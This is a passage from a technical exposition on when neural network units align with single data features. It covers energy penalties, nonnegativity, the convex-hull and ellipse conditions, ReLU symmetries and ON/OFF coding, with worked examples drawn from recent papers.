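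That conjecture is too strong. Multiplying a code by t and dividing its readout by t multiplies the energy by t² and divides the readout norm by t². At the best t, the loss is

2√(β × energy × readout norm)

Changing β rescales every code's loss by the same factor, so it can't change which code is best. The best code has the lowest product of energy and readout norm, and a mixed code can have a lower product than a code with one feature per unit.

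Suppose again that there are two uniform features, and that the columns of D have length 1 and a positive cosine c. If each unit in the aligned code is given a small weight q on the other feature, then to first order the energy rises by a fraction 1.5q, because the bias is larger. The readout norm falls by a fraction 2cq, because the code's directions now overlap in the same way as the data's. Mixing is therefore better than alignment if c exceeds 3/4. With c = 0.9 and a readout norm of 2, the best aligned code has an energy of 2.67, while a code with weights of 0.92 and 0.092 in each unit has an energy of 2.62. This small gain makes every aligned code suboptimal, however small β is.

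Below the threshold, the aligned code stays exactly optimal. This is another effect of the sharp corner in the energy. A little overlap between columns gives a benefit proportional to q, but it adds a larger penalty that is also proportional to q.

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) derive a necessary and sufficient condition for alignment in linear codes. It applies to any D with linearly independent columns, with penalties on both incoming and outgoing weights. As the weight penalty shrinks, the condition gives the same threshold of 3/4 in this example. They also find that overlapping columns can instead make an aligned code optimal for data that would otherwise favour a mixed one.

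### Categories and classifiers

Whittington and colleagues prove a separate theorem for categories, which exclude each other, unlike independent features, which can all be active at once. The theorem assumes that exactly one of several equally likely categories is present at a time, and that a linear readout of fixed norm must output an equally scaled, orthogonal mixture of the category labels. Under these conditions, no unit in the lowest-energy nonnegative code responds to more than one category.

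No bias is involved. Each category has its own activation vector, and if these vectors are short, the readout can stay small only if they are orthogonal. Nonnegative vectors are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both, as in Plumbley's argument. With two categories, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same energy as (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), but a readout that recovers the labels themselves has a squared norm of 2 for the first pair and 25.5 for the second.

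In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) extend the cross-term argument to classifiers whose inputs are nonlinear functions of the features. They derive the linearity that Whittington and colleagues have to assume. Suppose that the true log-odds between classes are linear in the features, and that a network with a linear readout learns the true class probabilities. Its log-odds must then equal the true ones. If the last hidden layer has exactly as many units as features, and the classes depend on all the features, that layer must also be linear in the features.

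They then assume that the features are nonnegative and follow independent exponential distributions within each class. When the total variance within classes is fixed, the activity energy is again a constant plus products of different weights in the same unit. These products now come from the features' positive means instead of a bias, and they vanish under the same condition.

Zhou and Klindt trained networks on five such features and 100 classes, with a ReLU on the last hidden layer. They scored alignment by pairing units with features and averaging the correlations. The score was 0.994 with weight decay and 0.829 without it. A linear readout could recover the features almost perfectly in both cases, so weight decay affected how the network arranged the features rather than whether it found them.

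One control does not fit the theorem. A network with weight decay but no ReLU on that layer still scored 0.968, even though its activity could go negative. Training used a variant of Adam, for which the rotational symmetry argument does not hold, so the optimiser may have contributed. Either way, a high score in this experiment is not by itself evidence that the nonnegativity constraint produced it.

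### Experiments with each constraint removed

Whittington and colleagues tested their theory on networks trained with penalties on negative activity, activity energy and weight energy. Some networks used a ReLU instead of the penalty on negative activity.

The simplest experiment used the linear networks described earlier, whose input was an orthogonal mixture of six independent features. Each network had 188 hidden units and was trained on 200,000 examples to output a different linear mixture of the features, with Gaussian weights. After 300,000 updates, the networks with all three penalties had a separate group of units for each feature. Averaged over five random seeds, the results showed mixed units when any one of the three penalties was removed.

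The theory predicts each of these failures. These networks also used Adam, but here the units stayed mixed without the nonnegativity penalty, so Adam alone was not enough to align them. Adding an L1 sparsity penalty on activity did not align the units either.

The experiment also goes slightly beyond the second theorem. The target's mixing matrix was a random 6 × 6 one, and two random columns of length 6 typically have a cosine of about 0.4. The units aligned with the features despite this overlap, which is consistent with the threshold in the two-feature example.

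In deeper networks with five hidden layers of ReLU units, every layer became aligned on the same linear data. When each input variable was cubed, so that the network had to undo a nonlinearity, only the later layers became aligned. The theorem applies most directly to the last hidden layer, because a linear readout follows it.

The autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input, received 50 observed variables generated from six features and had ten units for their code. With a linear mixture and a linear encoder, units specialised in single features only when all the constraints were present. The same happened in a nonlinear case that the theorems do not cover, where a random nonlinear network generated the data and the autoencoder had three hidden layers on each side of the code.

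Whittington and colleagues also used Shapes3D, a standard set of computer-generated images that vary in six known features. Their model was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each image as a Gaussian distribution over the code and is trained with a penalty for departing from a standard Gaussian. The penalty includes the squared mean of each unit, so it already limits activity energy. They added a ReLU to the means and a penalty on the weights of the decoder, the part of the network that reconstructs the image. They compared the result with β-VAE, a common method that multiplies the Gaussian penalty by a constant.

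Here they used the mutual information gap, which also requires each feature to have its own unit. Scores rose as the weight penalty got stronger, and were generally higher than those of β-VAE at any setting. The models with high scores also reconstructed the images well. On dSprites, a similar data set with five features, the high-scoring β-VAE models reconstructed images badly because they had stopped using some of their units.

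This supports the theorem less strongly than the linear experiments do, because a VAE adds separate noise to each unit of its code, and its loss can therefore favour particular directions even without a ReLU. Comparing β-VAE with and without a ReLU on the means is more informative. Adding the ReLU raised the scores, which suggests that nonnegativity helped beyond any alignment the VAE's loss produces by itself.

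## Which data make the aligned code the cheapest?

The theorems of Whittington and colleagues assume that features are independent, which is rarely true of real data. Dorrell and colleagues dropped that assumption and derived a condition that applies to any finite data set.

Their network is a linear autoencoder with more units than features. As before, the code is linear and nonnegative, and a linear readout must recover every feature exactly. The loss is the activity energy plus λ times the weight energy of both layers.

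### Comparing a mixed unit with its split version

We subtract each feature's average, so every entry of e has mean zero. We then flip the sign of any feature whose minimum is further from zero than its maximum, and let mⱼ be the distance from zero to the minimum of feature j.

Now take a unit with weights w. As before, its energy is its variance plus its squared bias, and its cheapest bias is −min w·e, where the minimum is taken over the data. Suppose we replace this unit with one unit per feature, each with weight |wⱼ|. The new units need biases of |wⱼ|mⱼ, and their variances add up to the variance of the mixed unit minus the covariance terms. Mixing therefore costs this much more than splitting:

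(min w·e)² − Σⱼ wⱼ²mⱼ² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ cov(eⱼ, eₖ)

The theorem is that, ties aside, every optimal code is aligned if this cost is positive for all weights that involve at least two features. If the cost is negative for even one choice of weights, no aligned code is optimal. So for almost all data, the first two of the three claims are either both true or both false.

The weight penalty λ does not appear in the condition because splitting every mixed unit never raises the weight energy. Splitting a unit doesn't change the length of any column of M, so the incoming weight energy stays the same. For columns of given lengths, the outgoing weights are smallest when the columns are orthogonal, as they are in an aligned code.

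For the other direction, suppose the cost is negative for some w. Moving a little weight from the units of the best aligned code to a spare unit with weights εw lowers the activity energy in proportion to ε². It also makes the columns of M overlap by an amount proportional to ε², but the outgoing weight energy grows with the square of that overlap, so only in proportion to ε⁴. For any λ, the decrease in activity energy therefore outweighs the increase in weight energy when ε is small enough.

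### Drawing the condition as an ellipse

The condition also has a geometric form. Let F be the matrix with mⱼ² on its diagonal and −cov(eⱼ, eₖ) elsewhere. The cost of mixing is (min w·e)² − wᵀFw. When F is positive definite, the points y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 form an ellipse, and √(wᵀFw) measures how far the ellipse extends in the direction w. With two features, the convex hull of the data is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. The optimal code is aligned if the convex hull encloses the ellipse.

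Suppose the data are four equally likely points at (±1, ±1). The features are uncorrelated and m₁ = m₂ = 1, so the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The hull is a square that just encloses this circle, and the optimal code is aligned.

With four points at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), the features are still uncorrelated and the circle is the same. But the hull is now a diamond whose sides come within 0.71 of the centre, inside the circle, so the optimal code is mixed. With columns of length 1, the aligned code has energy 3 and the code rotated by 45 degrees has energy 2. The rotated units encode e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. Each is −1 or +1, and all four combinations occur, so the data form a square in the new coordinates.

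The eight points (±1, ±t) and (±t, ±1) connect the two cases. For t between 0 and 1, their convex hull is an octagon whose slanted sides are (1 + t)/√2 from the centre.

| t | Distance to slanted sides | Energy, aligned | Energy, rotated 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 3.04 | 2.48 |
| √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 | 1 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 0.6 | 1.13 | 3.36 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 6 |

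The switch comes at t = √2 − 1, where the octagon is regular and its slanted sides touch the circle.

The ellipse test can give the wrong answer when F has both positive and negative eigenvalues. Dorrell and colleagues write that the optimal code must then be mixed, because the set is unbounded and no hull can enclose it, but this doesn't follow from their own inequality. Suppose two features are each 1 in 10% of examples and 0 otherwise, and are both 1 in 5% of examples. After centring, m² is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.04, so F has a negative eigenvalue, but mixing increases the energy for every w. For instance, a unit that adds the two features has an energy of 0.3, while two separate units together have 0.2. Sparse, correlated features easily produce such cases, where the inequality is the safer test.

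### Range independence

Features are range independent if all combinations of their extreme values occur somewhere in the data. The optimal code is then aligned, however strongly the features are correlated. If all the weights are positive, a mixed unit's activity is the sum of the activities of the units that would replace it. These activities are never negative, so the mean square of their sum exceeds the sum of their mean squares. Negative weights only increase the mixed unit's mean square activity.

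Suppose e₁ and e₂ are each −1 or +1 and agree 90% of the time, so their covariance is 0.8. The lowest-cost way to mix them in equal amounts is the unit e₁ − e₂ + 2, which has a cost of 4.4, compared with 4 for two separate units. If the features agree 99% of the time, the cost of mixing falls to 4.04. The aligned code's advantage shrinks as the features agree more often, but it remains as long as all four combinations of values occur. The diamond has a mixed optimum even though its features are uncorrelated. Correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether the optimal code is aligned.

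Full corners are sufficient but not necessary, since the octagon with t = 0.6 has none and still favours alignment.

Dorrell and colleagues' corollary requires only that every two features can take their extremes together, which is too weak for three or more features. Take the four points (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Every pair of features takes all four combinations equally often, so any two are statistically independent, but the three never reach −1 together. The unit e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + 1 is 4 at the first point and 0 at the others, so its energy is 4, while three separate units have a total energy of 6. The optimal code is therefore mixed. Their informal version, which requires the data to include every corner of the box, is correct.

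A related rule applies to the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies an idealised version with an L1 penalty on activity. In this version, a set of features is stable if, when any one feature is off, the others still reach both ends of their range. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is active, an optimal dictionary cannot keep both as separate entries. Dorrell checked the pairwise version of this condition on a sparse autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 small. On the autoencoder's training data, none of 14 million feature pairs violated it, but some pairs did on German and French Wikipedia and on computer code.

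### Deleting corners from the training data

To test the theorem, Dorrell and colleagues constructed a data set for which the optimised linear network was aligned, but removing a single point made some units mixed. They also generated many other data sets and measured the angle between the most mixed unit's weights and the nearest feature axis. The inequality correctly predicted which data sets gave an angle of zero. The size of the violation was also a good predictor of how mixed the code became, although the theorem does not guarantee this. A standard measure of statistical dependence did not predict alignment.

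The theorem does not cover nonlinear networks, so the researchers tested only its qualitative predictions on them. They made the features dependent in three ways: cutting a corner off the data, removing data elsewhere, and adding correlations that left every corner in place. They then compared the trained networks' alignment scores at equal levels of statistical dependence.

One experiment used 9 × 9 images with a single bright pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position inside that region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. Its hidden layer had 25 ReLU units, with penalties on activity and weight energy. Trained on all 81 combinations, the network developed separate groups of units for "what" and "where". Without the ReLU and the penalties, its units mixed the two.

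Removing one corner combination left the units aligned, but removing more from the same corner produced mixed units. Removing both diagonals of the 9 × 9 grid of combinations, including all four corner points, also left the units aligned. The diagonal result is consistent with the linear theory. If the values run from −4 to 4, the ellipse is a circle of radius 4, and the hull without its corner points still extends beyond it, to 4.95 along each diagonal.

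A second experiment trained a nonlinear autoencoder with a six-unit code on three features. A third used Isaac3D, a set of realistic computer-generated images with known features, and varied six of those features. It used the latent quantization method of Hsu and colleagues, which limited each of the 12 code units to ten values.

Removing corners from the data reduced alignment most in all three experiments. Correlations that left every corner in place also reduced it, though less. One likely reason is that correlations make some corners rare, and a network that tolerates small errors can neglect rare examples. The theorem's explanation does not apply to the image result, because the method used there has no activity penalty. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that restricting each unit to a few values has a similar effect to the penalty, but they do not prove it.

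### Frequencies in recurrent networks

A recurrent network computes its activity at each time step from its activity at the step before. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks, again with nonnegative activity and energy penalties, to produce two cosine waves of different frequencies. They tested whether each unit would carry only one frequency. The pairs of values that the two waves take over a long run form a data set whose shape depends on the ratio of the frequencies.

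If the ratio of the waves' frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values. They are therefore range independent, and the optimal code represents them in separate units.

If the faster frequency is a whole multiple of the slower one, the fast wave is at the same point in its cycle every time the slow wave reaches its minimum. A unit can therefore add the fast wave so that it peaks at each of those minima. For a ratio of 2, the sum cos(t) + ¼cos(2t) never falls below −0.75. Mixing therefore reduces the total squared bias from 1 + 1/16 = 1.06 for two separate units to 0.56 for one mixed unit.

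A ratio such as 3/2 removes this advantage. The fast wave completes one and a half cycles between successive minima of the slow wave, so if it raises one minimum, it lowers the next by the same amount. Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that all such fractional ratios favour alignment, but they prove this only for waves with a particular relative timing.

The trained networks followed the predicted pattern, with mixed units for whole-number ratios and separate units for other ratios. The same pattern appeared in ReLU networks that received pulses at two frequencies and had to output waves at their sum and difference. In a short run, a ratio close to a whole number has the same effect as the whole number, because the waves have too little time to drift apart.

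They also trained ReLU networks to imitate other recurrent networks whose hidden activity they could control. Units became mixed when corners were missing from that activity, and more slowly when the corners were sparsely populated. When the corners were intact, the units stayed mostly aligned even if the activity was correlated.

### When the features arrive mixed

So far the autoencoder has received the features directly. The condition in *Convex Efficient Coding* also applies when the network receives and must reconstruct a mixture of the features, x = De, where the columns of the mixing matrix D may overlap.

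The weight energy is lower when the code's directions overlap in the same way as the columns of D, as in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.9. A positive cosine favours units that respond to both features with the same sign, and a negative cosine favours units that respond to them with opposite signs.

The test keeps its form, with a new matrix:

F = λRGR − λG⁻¹ − C

Here G = DᵀD holds the inner products between the columns of D, and C is the covariance matrix of the features. R is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, chosen so that the diagonal entries of F are again mⱼ². If the columns of D are orthogonal and have length 1, F reduces to the earlier matrix.

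Dorrell and colleagues call the features tightly scattered if they meet two conditions:

- The convex hull of the centred features encloses the ellipse that F defines.
- The hull and the ellipse touch only where their shared tangent is perpendicular to the axis of a feature.

They prove that tight scattering is necessary and sufficient for every optimal code to be aligned and to represent every feature. To their knowledge, earlier results for this kind of factorization gave only sufficient conditions. The second condition deals with ties, as with the regular octagon, which also touches the circle on its slanted sides and for which the rotated code is exactly as good as the aligned one.

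Two small examples show both effects of overlap. They assume that the columns of D have length 1 and cosine c, and that λ is very small. If the two features also have the same variance v and the same m, the off-diagonal entry of F is

c(v + m²) − cov(e₁, e₂)

For the square with points at (±1, ±1), this entry is 2c. The ellipse stays inside the square as long as 2c is between −1 and 1, so a cosine c above 0.5 causes mixing in data that would otherwise favour alignment. The limit now also depends on the weight penalty, and falls to about 0.24 when λ = 1.

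Overlap can also prevent mixing. In one example, the data consist of the six equally likely points (1, −1), (−1, 1), (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Because the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are missing, a unit that adds the features needs only a small bias. Here v = 2/3, m = 1 and the covariance is −1/3, so the off-diagonal entry is (5c + 1)/3. The hull encloses the ellipse only if this entry lies between −1 and −1/2, which requires c to be between −0.8 and −0.5.

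The optimal code is mixed when the columns are orthogonal but aligned when their cosine is −0.6, because units that add the features then require just enough extra weight energy to cancel the saving in activity. Dorrell and colleagues built a data set for each effect, and their numerical solutions agreed with the theory.

### Why a local test is enough

The proof of tight scattering starts from the best aligned code and checks whether any small change would improve it. Ordinarily, a very different mixed code could still be better. *Convex Efficient Coding* rules this out by rewriting the problem in terms of a similarity matrix Q, whose entries are the inner products between the activation vectors of each pair of data points.

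The problem is not convex in the activations. The codes (e₁, e₂) and (e₂, e₁) are equally good, but their average has (e₁ + e₂)/2 in both units, so no readout can recover the features from it. Both codes have the same Q, because swapping units doesn't change any inner product.

Scaling two codes by √½ and placing them side by side gives a code whose similarity matrix is the average of the original two. The combined code is still nonnegative and linear, and it still encodes the features. The activity energy is linear in Q, and the weight energy is convex in Q. With enough units to hold such combined codes, any local minimum in Q is therefore a global minimum.

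For the octagon with t = 0.2, extra units let the network move from the aligned code to the rotated one without first raising the energy. If the network has only two units and its code turns gradually from the aligned position, the energy rises from 3.04 to 3.12 at 11 degrees, then falls to 2.48 at 45 degrees. With four units, the aligned pair can fade out while the rotated pair fades in. The energy then falls linearly from 3.04 to 2.48, while the weight energy stays constant.

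Dorrell and colleagues assume that having more units than data points is enough for convexity. Dorrell later gives a stricter requirement for nonnegative codes, because some similarity matrices need more nonnegative units than there are data points. For N data points, N(N + 1)/2 units are always enough, which is 36 units for eight data points and 5,050 for a hundred.

The theorem does not require such wide networks. An aligned code that is optimal among very wide networks uses only one unit per feature, so it is also optimal among narrower networks that have room for it. Where the condition fails, one spare unit is enough for another code to do better than the aligned one.

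Convexity does not make the problem easy to solve. Deciding whether Q could come from nonnegative activity is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Checking whether a hull encloses an ellipse is simple for two features, but such checks are often NP-hard too with many features. Convexity in Q also does not settle the third claim, because training changes the weights of a fixed-width network and does not move freely through the space of similarity matrices.

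### Rare corners and other limits

The theorems assume perfect reconstruction, which gives rare examples unrealistic influence. A corner that occurs once in a million examples still raises the bias of every mixed unit that would otherwise go negative there.

Dorrell and colleagues tested this with the four corners of a square, one with a probability of 1% and the others with 33% each. With a heavy penalty on reconstruction errors, the code was aligned. With a lighter penalty, the network reconstructed the data less accurately and its units were mixed. *Convex Efficient Coding* gives a version of tight scattering for networks that trade errors against energy. In this version, the ellipse depends on the strength of the penalties. In one simulation, the same data produced aligned units under weak regularization and mixed units under strong regularization.

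The exact condition also applies only to features that are single numbers. A compass direction, for example, needs two coordinates in a linear code. For features with several coordinates, Dorrell and colleagues prove that range independence is sufficient for alignment, but they do not give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

Range independence also guarantees alignment when the activity penalty uses a power other than the square, as long as that power is above 1. With the L1 penalty, a mixed unit can incur the same penalty as its split version, so some optimal codes may be mixed even when every corner is present.

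## What do elementwise nonlinearities add, and what do they undo?

The theorems about energy apply to linear codes, which need a bias to keep their activity nonnegative. A ReLU instead sets negative values to zero. This gives the layer a privileged basis even without an energy penalty, but it also makes nonlinear codes possible, and some of these avoid the extra energy that mixed units need in linear codes.

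### Which linear maps pass through a ReLU

In a linear layer, the next layer's weights can undo any rotation of the hidden units. With a ReLU in between, this works in general only if transforming the activity before the ReLU has the same effect as some linear map after it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, ask which invertible matrices T have a partner T′ such that

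ReLU(Tz) = T′ ReLU(z) for every z

The answer is that T can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Three kinds of test vector are enough to prove it:

1. Let z be −1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. Then ReLU(z) is zero, so the left side must be zero too, which means that column k of T has no negative entries.
2. Let z be 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The left side is now column k of T, and the right side is column k of T′, so the two matrices are equal.
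3. Let z be 1 in position k and −s in position l. The right side is still column k of T. But if some row of T has positive entries in both columns, a large s makes the left side zero in that row. So no row has two nonzero entries.

The 37-degree rotation fails the first test. A ReLU maps the vector (0, −1) to (0, 0) and the rotated vector (0.6, −0.8) to (0.6, 0), but no matrix maps (0, 0) to (0.6, 0).

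Godfrey and colleagues get the same result for the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. For the sigmoid, they find that only reordering is possible. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU, also allows nothing beyond reordering and rescaling.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the difference on small convolutional networks that classify images. They transformed the incoming weights of one layer in a trained network, froze everything up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The networks recovered much more of their accuracy after a random reordering and positive rescaling than after a random rotation.

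Some nonlinearities do not single out the units. For example, tanh(‖z‖) z/‖z‖ shrinks the vector z without changing its direction. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) calls such functions isotropic because they commute with every rotation. This function and the ordinary elementwise tanh both map (1, 0) to (0.76, 0). On (0.6, 0.8), the isotropic function gives (0.46, 0.61), which has the same direction as the input, while the elementwise tanh gives (0.54, 0.66), which has a different direction.

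Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, trained autoencoders that differed only in whether the nonlinearity was elementwise or isotropic. Activity tended to gather in discrete clusters around the special directions with the elementwise function, and to stay continuous with the isotropic one. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity shapes the representation, although the clusters need not correspond to features in the data.

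Godfrey and colleagues looked at features more directly by counting how many units of an image classifier responded to a labelled visual concept, before and after rotating the layer. The count fell as the rotation grew in a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks end in a ReLU. It did not fall in a version without that final ReLU, and it rose in a third architecture without one. Before rotation, the two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer such units. So the ReLU's axes matched human concepts better than random directions did, which is consistent with the commutation argument but doesn't follow from it.

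### From linear agreement to agreement unit by unit

*Contravariance Theory* uses a related argument to compare two networks, A and B, that solve the same task. Suppose an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns A's activity before the ReLU into B's without losing any dimensions, and another such map does the same one layer later. Then applying the first map followed by B's layer must give the same result as applying A's layer followed by the second map.

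This leaves little freedom in how the units correspond:

1. While no unit crosses zero, a ReLU layer is an affine function. A's next layer therefore bends only where the input to one of A's units is zero, and B's next layer bends only where the input to one of B's units is zero.
2. An affine map that preserves all dimensions can neither create a bend nor remove one. The two networks must therefore bend at the same places in the data.
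3. Each unit's bend lies along a flat surface, which is a line if there are two features. A finite number of B's surfaces can cover one of A's only if one of them coincides with it over some stretch.
4. Two affine functions that are zero on the same surface are multiples of each other. So some unit of B receives the same input as A's unit, up to a scale factor.

For example, suppose the inputs to network A's two units are e₁ and e₂, and the inputs to network B's units are e₁ and e₂ rotated by 37 degrees. Before the ReLU, the two networks are the same up to a linear map. After it, A's outputs bend along the lines e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 0, while B's bend along 0.8e₁ = 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ = −0.8e₂. If both networks use these bends, no linear map can match their next layers.

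The scale factor can be negative because the argument uses only the location of the bend. For softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, the proof uses curvature instead of bends, and the matched inputs must be identical.

The theorem covers only units that the task uses. The data must cross the unit's zero point, the next layer must give the unit a nonzero weight, and no other unit in the same network may bend at the same place. If every network of the given architecture needs at least 60 such units to solve the task, and A's layer has 100, then at least 60% of A's units have a counterpart in B. The paper measures task difficulty by this minimum number of units. A second version allows small errors in the linear match, but it contains constants that the paper does not calculate.

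*Contravariance Theory* argues that the networks match linearly because agreement at the last layer spreads backwards, from each layer to the one before. This step requires networks with no redundant units, and it can fail for an exceptional set of weights. Randomly chosen weights would almost never fall into that set, but the paper leaves open whether training also avoids it. In transformers, the unit-by-unit result applies inside the MLP blocks but not to the residual stream.

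Experiments by Godfrey and colleagues suggest that real networks match only partly at this level. The researchers joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start. When they allowed any affine map at the join, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When the map could only reorder units and rescale them by positive factors, the loss of accuracy was noticeably larger, though still below 10% at all but one layer.

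Even perfect agreement between two networks would not show that their units align with individual features, because both could have the same mixed unit, such as one with input 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. Some tasks require a mixed unit even when the nonlinearity fixes the axes. For example, if a network with one hidden ReLU layer must compute |e₁ + e₂|, the target bends along the line e₁ + e₂ = 0, so at least one unit must have its zero point there, and that unit mixes the two features.

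### A mixed code with half the energy

The counterexample in the corrigendum by Whittington and colleagues shows what a ReLU can undo. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2
v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2

The code has four units, with activities ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). Each activity depends on both features. The readout recovers u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u), recovers v the same way, and then rotates back. If the columns of the mixing matrix D are orthogonal with length 1, the squared norm of the readout is 4.

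Only one unit in each pair is active at a time, so the squared length of the activation vector is u² + v². Its average is 2/3, the total variance of the two features, with no bias adding to it. By the formula from the corrected theorem, a linear code with the same readout norm has an average squared length of at least 4/3.

The difference is easiest to see at (0, 0), where all four units of the paired code are zero. The best linear code has units 0.71(e₁ + 1) and 0.71(e₂ + 1), which both equal 0.71 there, so the squared length is 1.

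This calculation holds for any rotation angle, not only 45 degrees. A rotation preserves length, so u² + v² = e₁² + e₂² at every data point. The readout norm also stays at 4.

| Rotation | Energy, linear code | Energy, paired code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees (aligned) | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 | 2/3 |
| 37 degrees | 2.29 | 2/3 |
| 45 degrees | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 | 2/3 |

The energy of a linear code rises steeply as soon as a unit starts to mix features, but mixing doesn't change the energy of a paired code. It doesn't change the energy of the incoming weights either, so neither penalty pushes a mixed paired code towards the axes during training. This holds for any distribution of the features, because the lengths are equal at every data point. Missing corners and correlations therefore make no difference for paired codes, although they determine the outcome for linear ones.

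Whittington and colleagues prove that no nonnegative code with this readout norm can have a mean energy below 2/3. The proof compares the activation vectors at e and −e. The readout must map the difference between these vectors to a feature difference of 2e, and with a norm of 4 it can do so only if the mean squared length of the activation difference is at least 4/3. For two nonnegative vectors, the squared length of the difference is at most the sum of their squared lengths. Since e and −e are equally likely, the mean energy is at least half of 4/3, or 2/3.

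A code reaches this bound only if no unit is active at both e and −e. The conditions for equality imply that, with four units, the optimal codes are exactly the rotations of the paired code, up to reordering the units. So the first of the three claims holds, because an aligned optimum exists, but the second fails, because almost all optima are mixed.

This seems to conflict with the proof that a ReLU breaks rotational symmetry. But that proof demands a match for every possible activation vector, and the inputs to a paired layer are always of the form (u, v, −u, −v). The next layer reads only the differences within pairs, where the two bends cancel:

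ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t

The layer thus behaves like a linear layer with one unit for each pair, and it has the same freedom to rotate. The definition of a used unit in *Contravariance Theory* excludes this case because both units in a pair bend at the same place.

### When one variable takes two units

Pairs like these exist in the retina, where ON cells respond to increases in a signal and OFF cells to decreases. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues work out when it is optimal to split a single variable x this way. In their model, the units may be any nonnegative functions of x, a linear readout with a constant must recover x, and the loss is the activity energy plus λ times the readout norm.

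They find that the best code contains at most two kinds of unit. ON units respond in proportion to ReLU(x − b), and OFF units in proportion to ReLU(b − x), with the same threshold b. Depending on the data, b lies either inside the range of x, so the code contains both kinds, or at one end of that range, so it contains only one.

To find the switching point, let x have a minimum of 0, and let S be the probability that x = 0. Start with a single ON unit and raise its threshold from 0 to a small b. This has two effects, each given here as a multiple of 2√λ:

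- The ON unit is now less active, which saves b × (mean of x)/√(mean of x²).
- The readout can no longer tell x = 0 from x = b, so an OFF unit has to be active at x = 0, which costs b√S.

Splitting is therefore better than using a single unit if S, the fraction of the time that x is 0, is less than (mean of x)²/(mean of x²), and worse if S is greater.

Suppose x is 0 with probability p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The right side is then 0.75(1 − p), so the switch happens at p = 3/7, or about 43%. By contrast, a variable spread uniformly between −1 and 1 is almost never at its minimum, and splitting it at 0 lowers the total loss by 29%.

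Dorrell and colleagues suggest that this explains why dense codes in the retina split variables into ON and OFF channels while sparse codes in the cortex do not. The threshold matched their simulations. Others had already conjectured that sparsity controls the split, but had not derived the threshold.

An ON unit and an OFF unit for the same feature are both axis-aligned, because each depends on one feature. The split matters for alignment because it makes the rotated pairs possible. With sparse features, rotation raises the loss again. Suppose two independent features are each 1 in 10% of examples and 0 otherwise. The aligned code needs one unit per feature. After the 37-degree rotation, 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ is never negative and needs one unit, but 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ takes both signs and needs two. With each unit scaled to minimize the loss, the loss is 0.63 × 2√λ for the aligned code and 0.75 × 2√λ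 for the rotated one.

### When the optimal units are unique

Dorrell and colleagues also ask, more generally, whether all optimal populations of the same size must contain the same units when the code is nonnegative, linear or not.

If the loss has a unique best similarity matrix, all optimal codes have the same inner products between activation vectors, so they must be rotations of one another. The units are then unique up to reordering if every other rotation makes some activity negative.

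Whether this happens depends on how widely the activations spread. A two-unit code that contains only the activation vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) can rotate by up to 26 degrees either way without any activation becoming negative. If the code contains (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), any rotation other than a reordering of the units makes some activation negative.

The sufficient conditions again compare the convex hull of the data with an ellipse, as in tight scattering, but the data points are now the activation vectors. Let μ be the vector of mean activities. The ellipse consists of the points μ + y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, where F is a positive definite matrix with the squared means μⱼ² on its diagonal. It therefore just reaches zero activity for each unit. The other entries of F are free. The units are unique if, for at least one choice of F:

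- the convex hull of the activation vectors encloses the ellipse, and
- the only planes through the origin that touch the ellipse while keeping all the data on one side are those where one unit's activity is zero.

For the proof, let each new unit be a weighted sum o·z of the old ones, where the weight vectors o are the rows of a rotation matrix. Because the hull encloses the ellipse, each new unit must also be nonnegative on the ellipse, which requires (o·μ)² ≥ oᵀFo. Summing this inequality over all the new units gives ‖μ‖² on both sides, so each inequality must be an equality. Every new unit therefore reaches zero on the ellipse, and by the second condition it can only be one of the old units.

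In the four-vector example, the means are both 1, and a circle of radius 1 around (1, 1) satisfies both conditions.

The conditions are not necessary as stated, although Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that they may be. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) are a counterexample. A rotation that keeps the first two nonnegative has no negative entries, so it must be a reordering, and the units are unique. The conditions still fail, because the ellipse has to touch both axes, and the hull is a triangle that meets each axis only at a sharp corner, where a smooth curve can't fit.

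One application of the conditions is to pairs of model grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Cells with different spacings met the conditions unless one cell's spatial frequency was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. In that case, a rotation could mix the two cells without making their activity negative.

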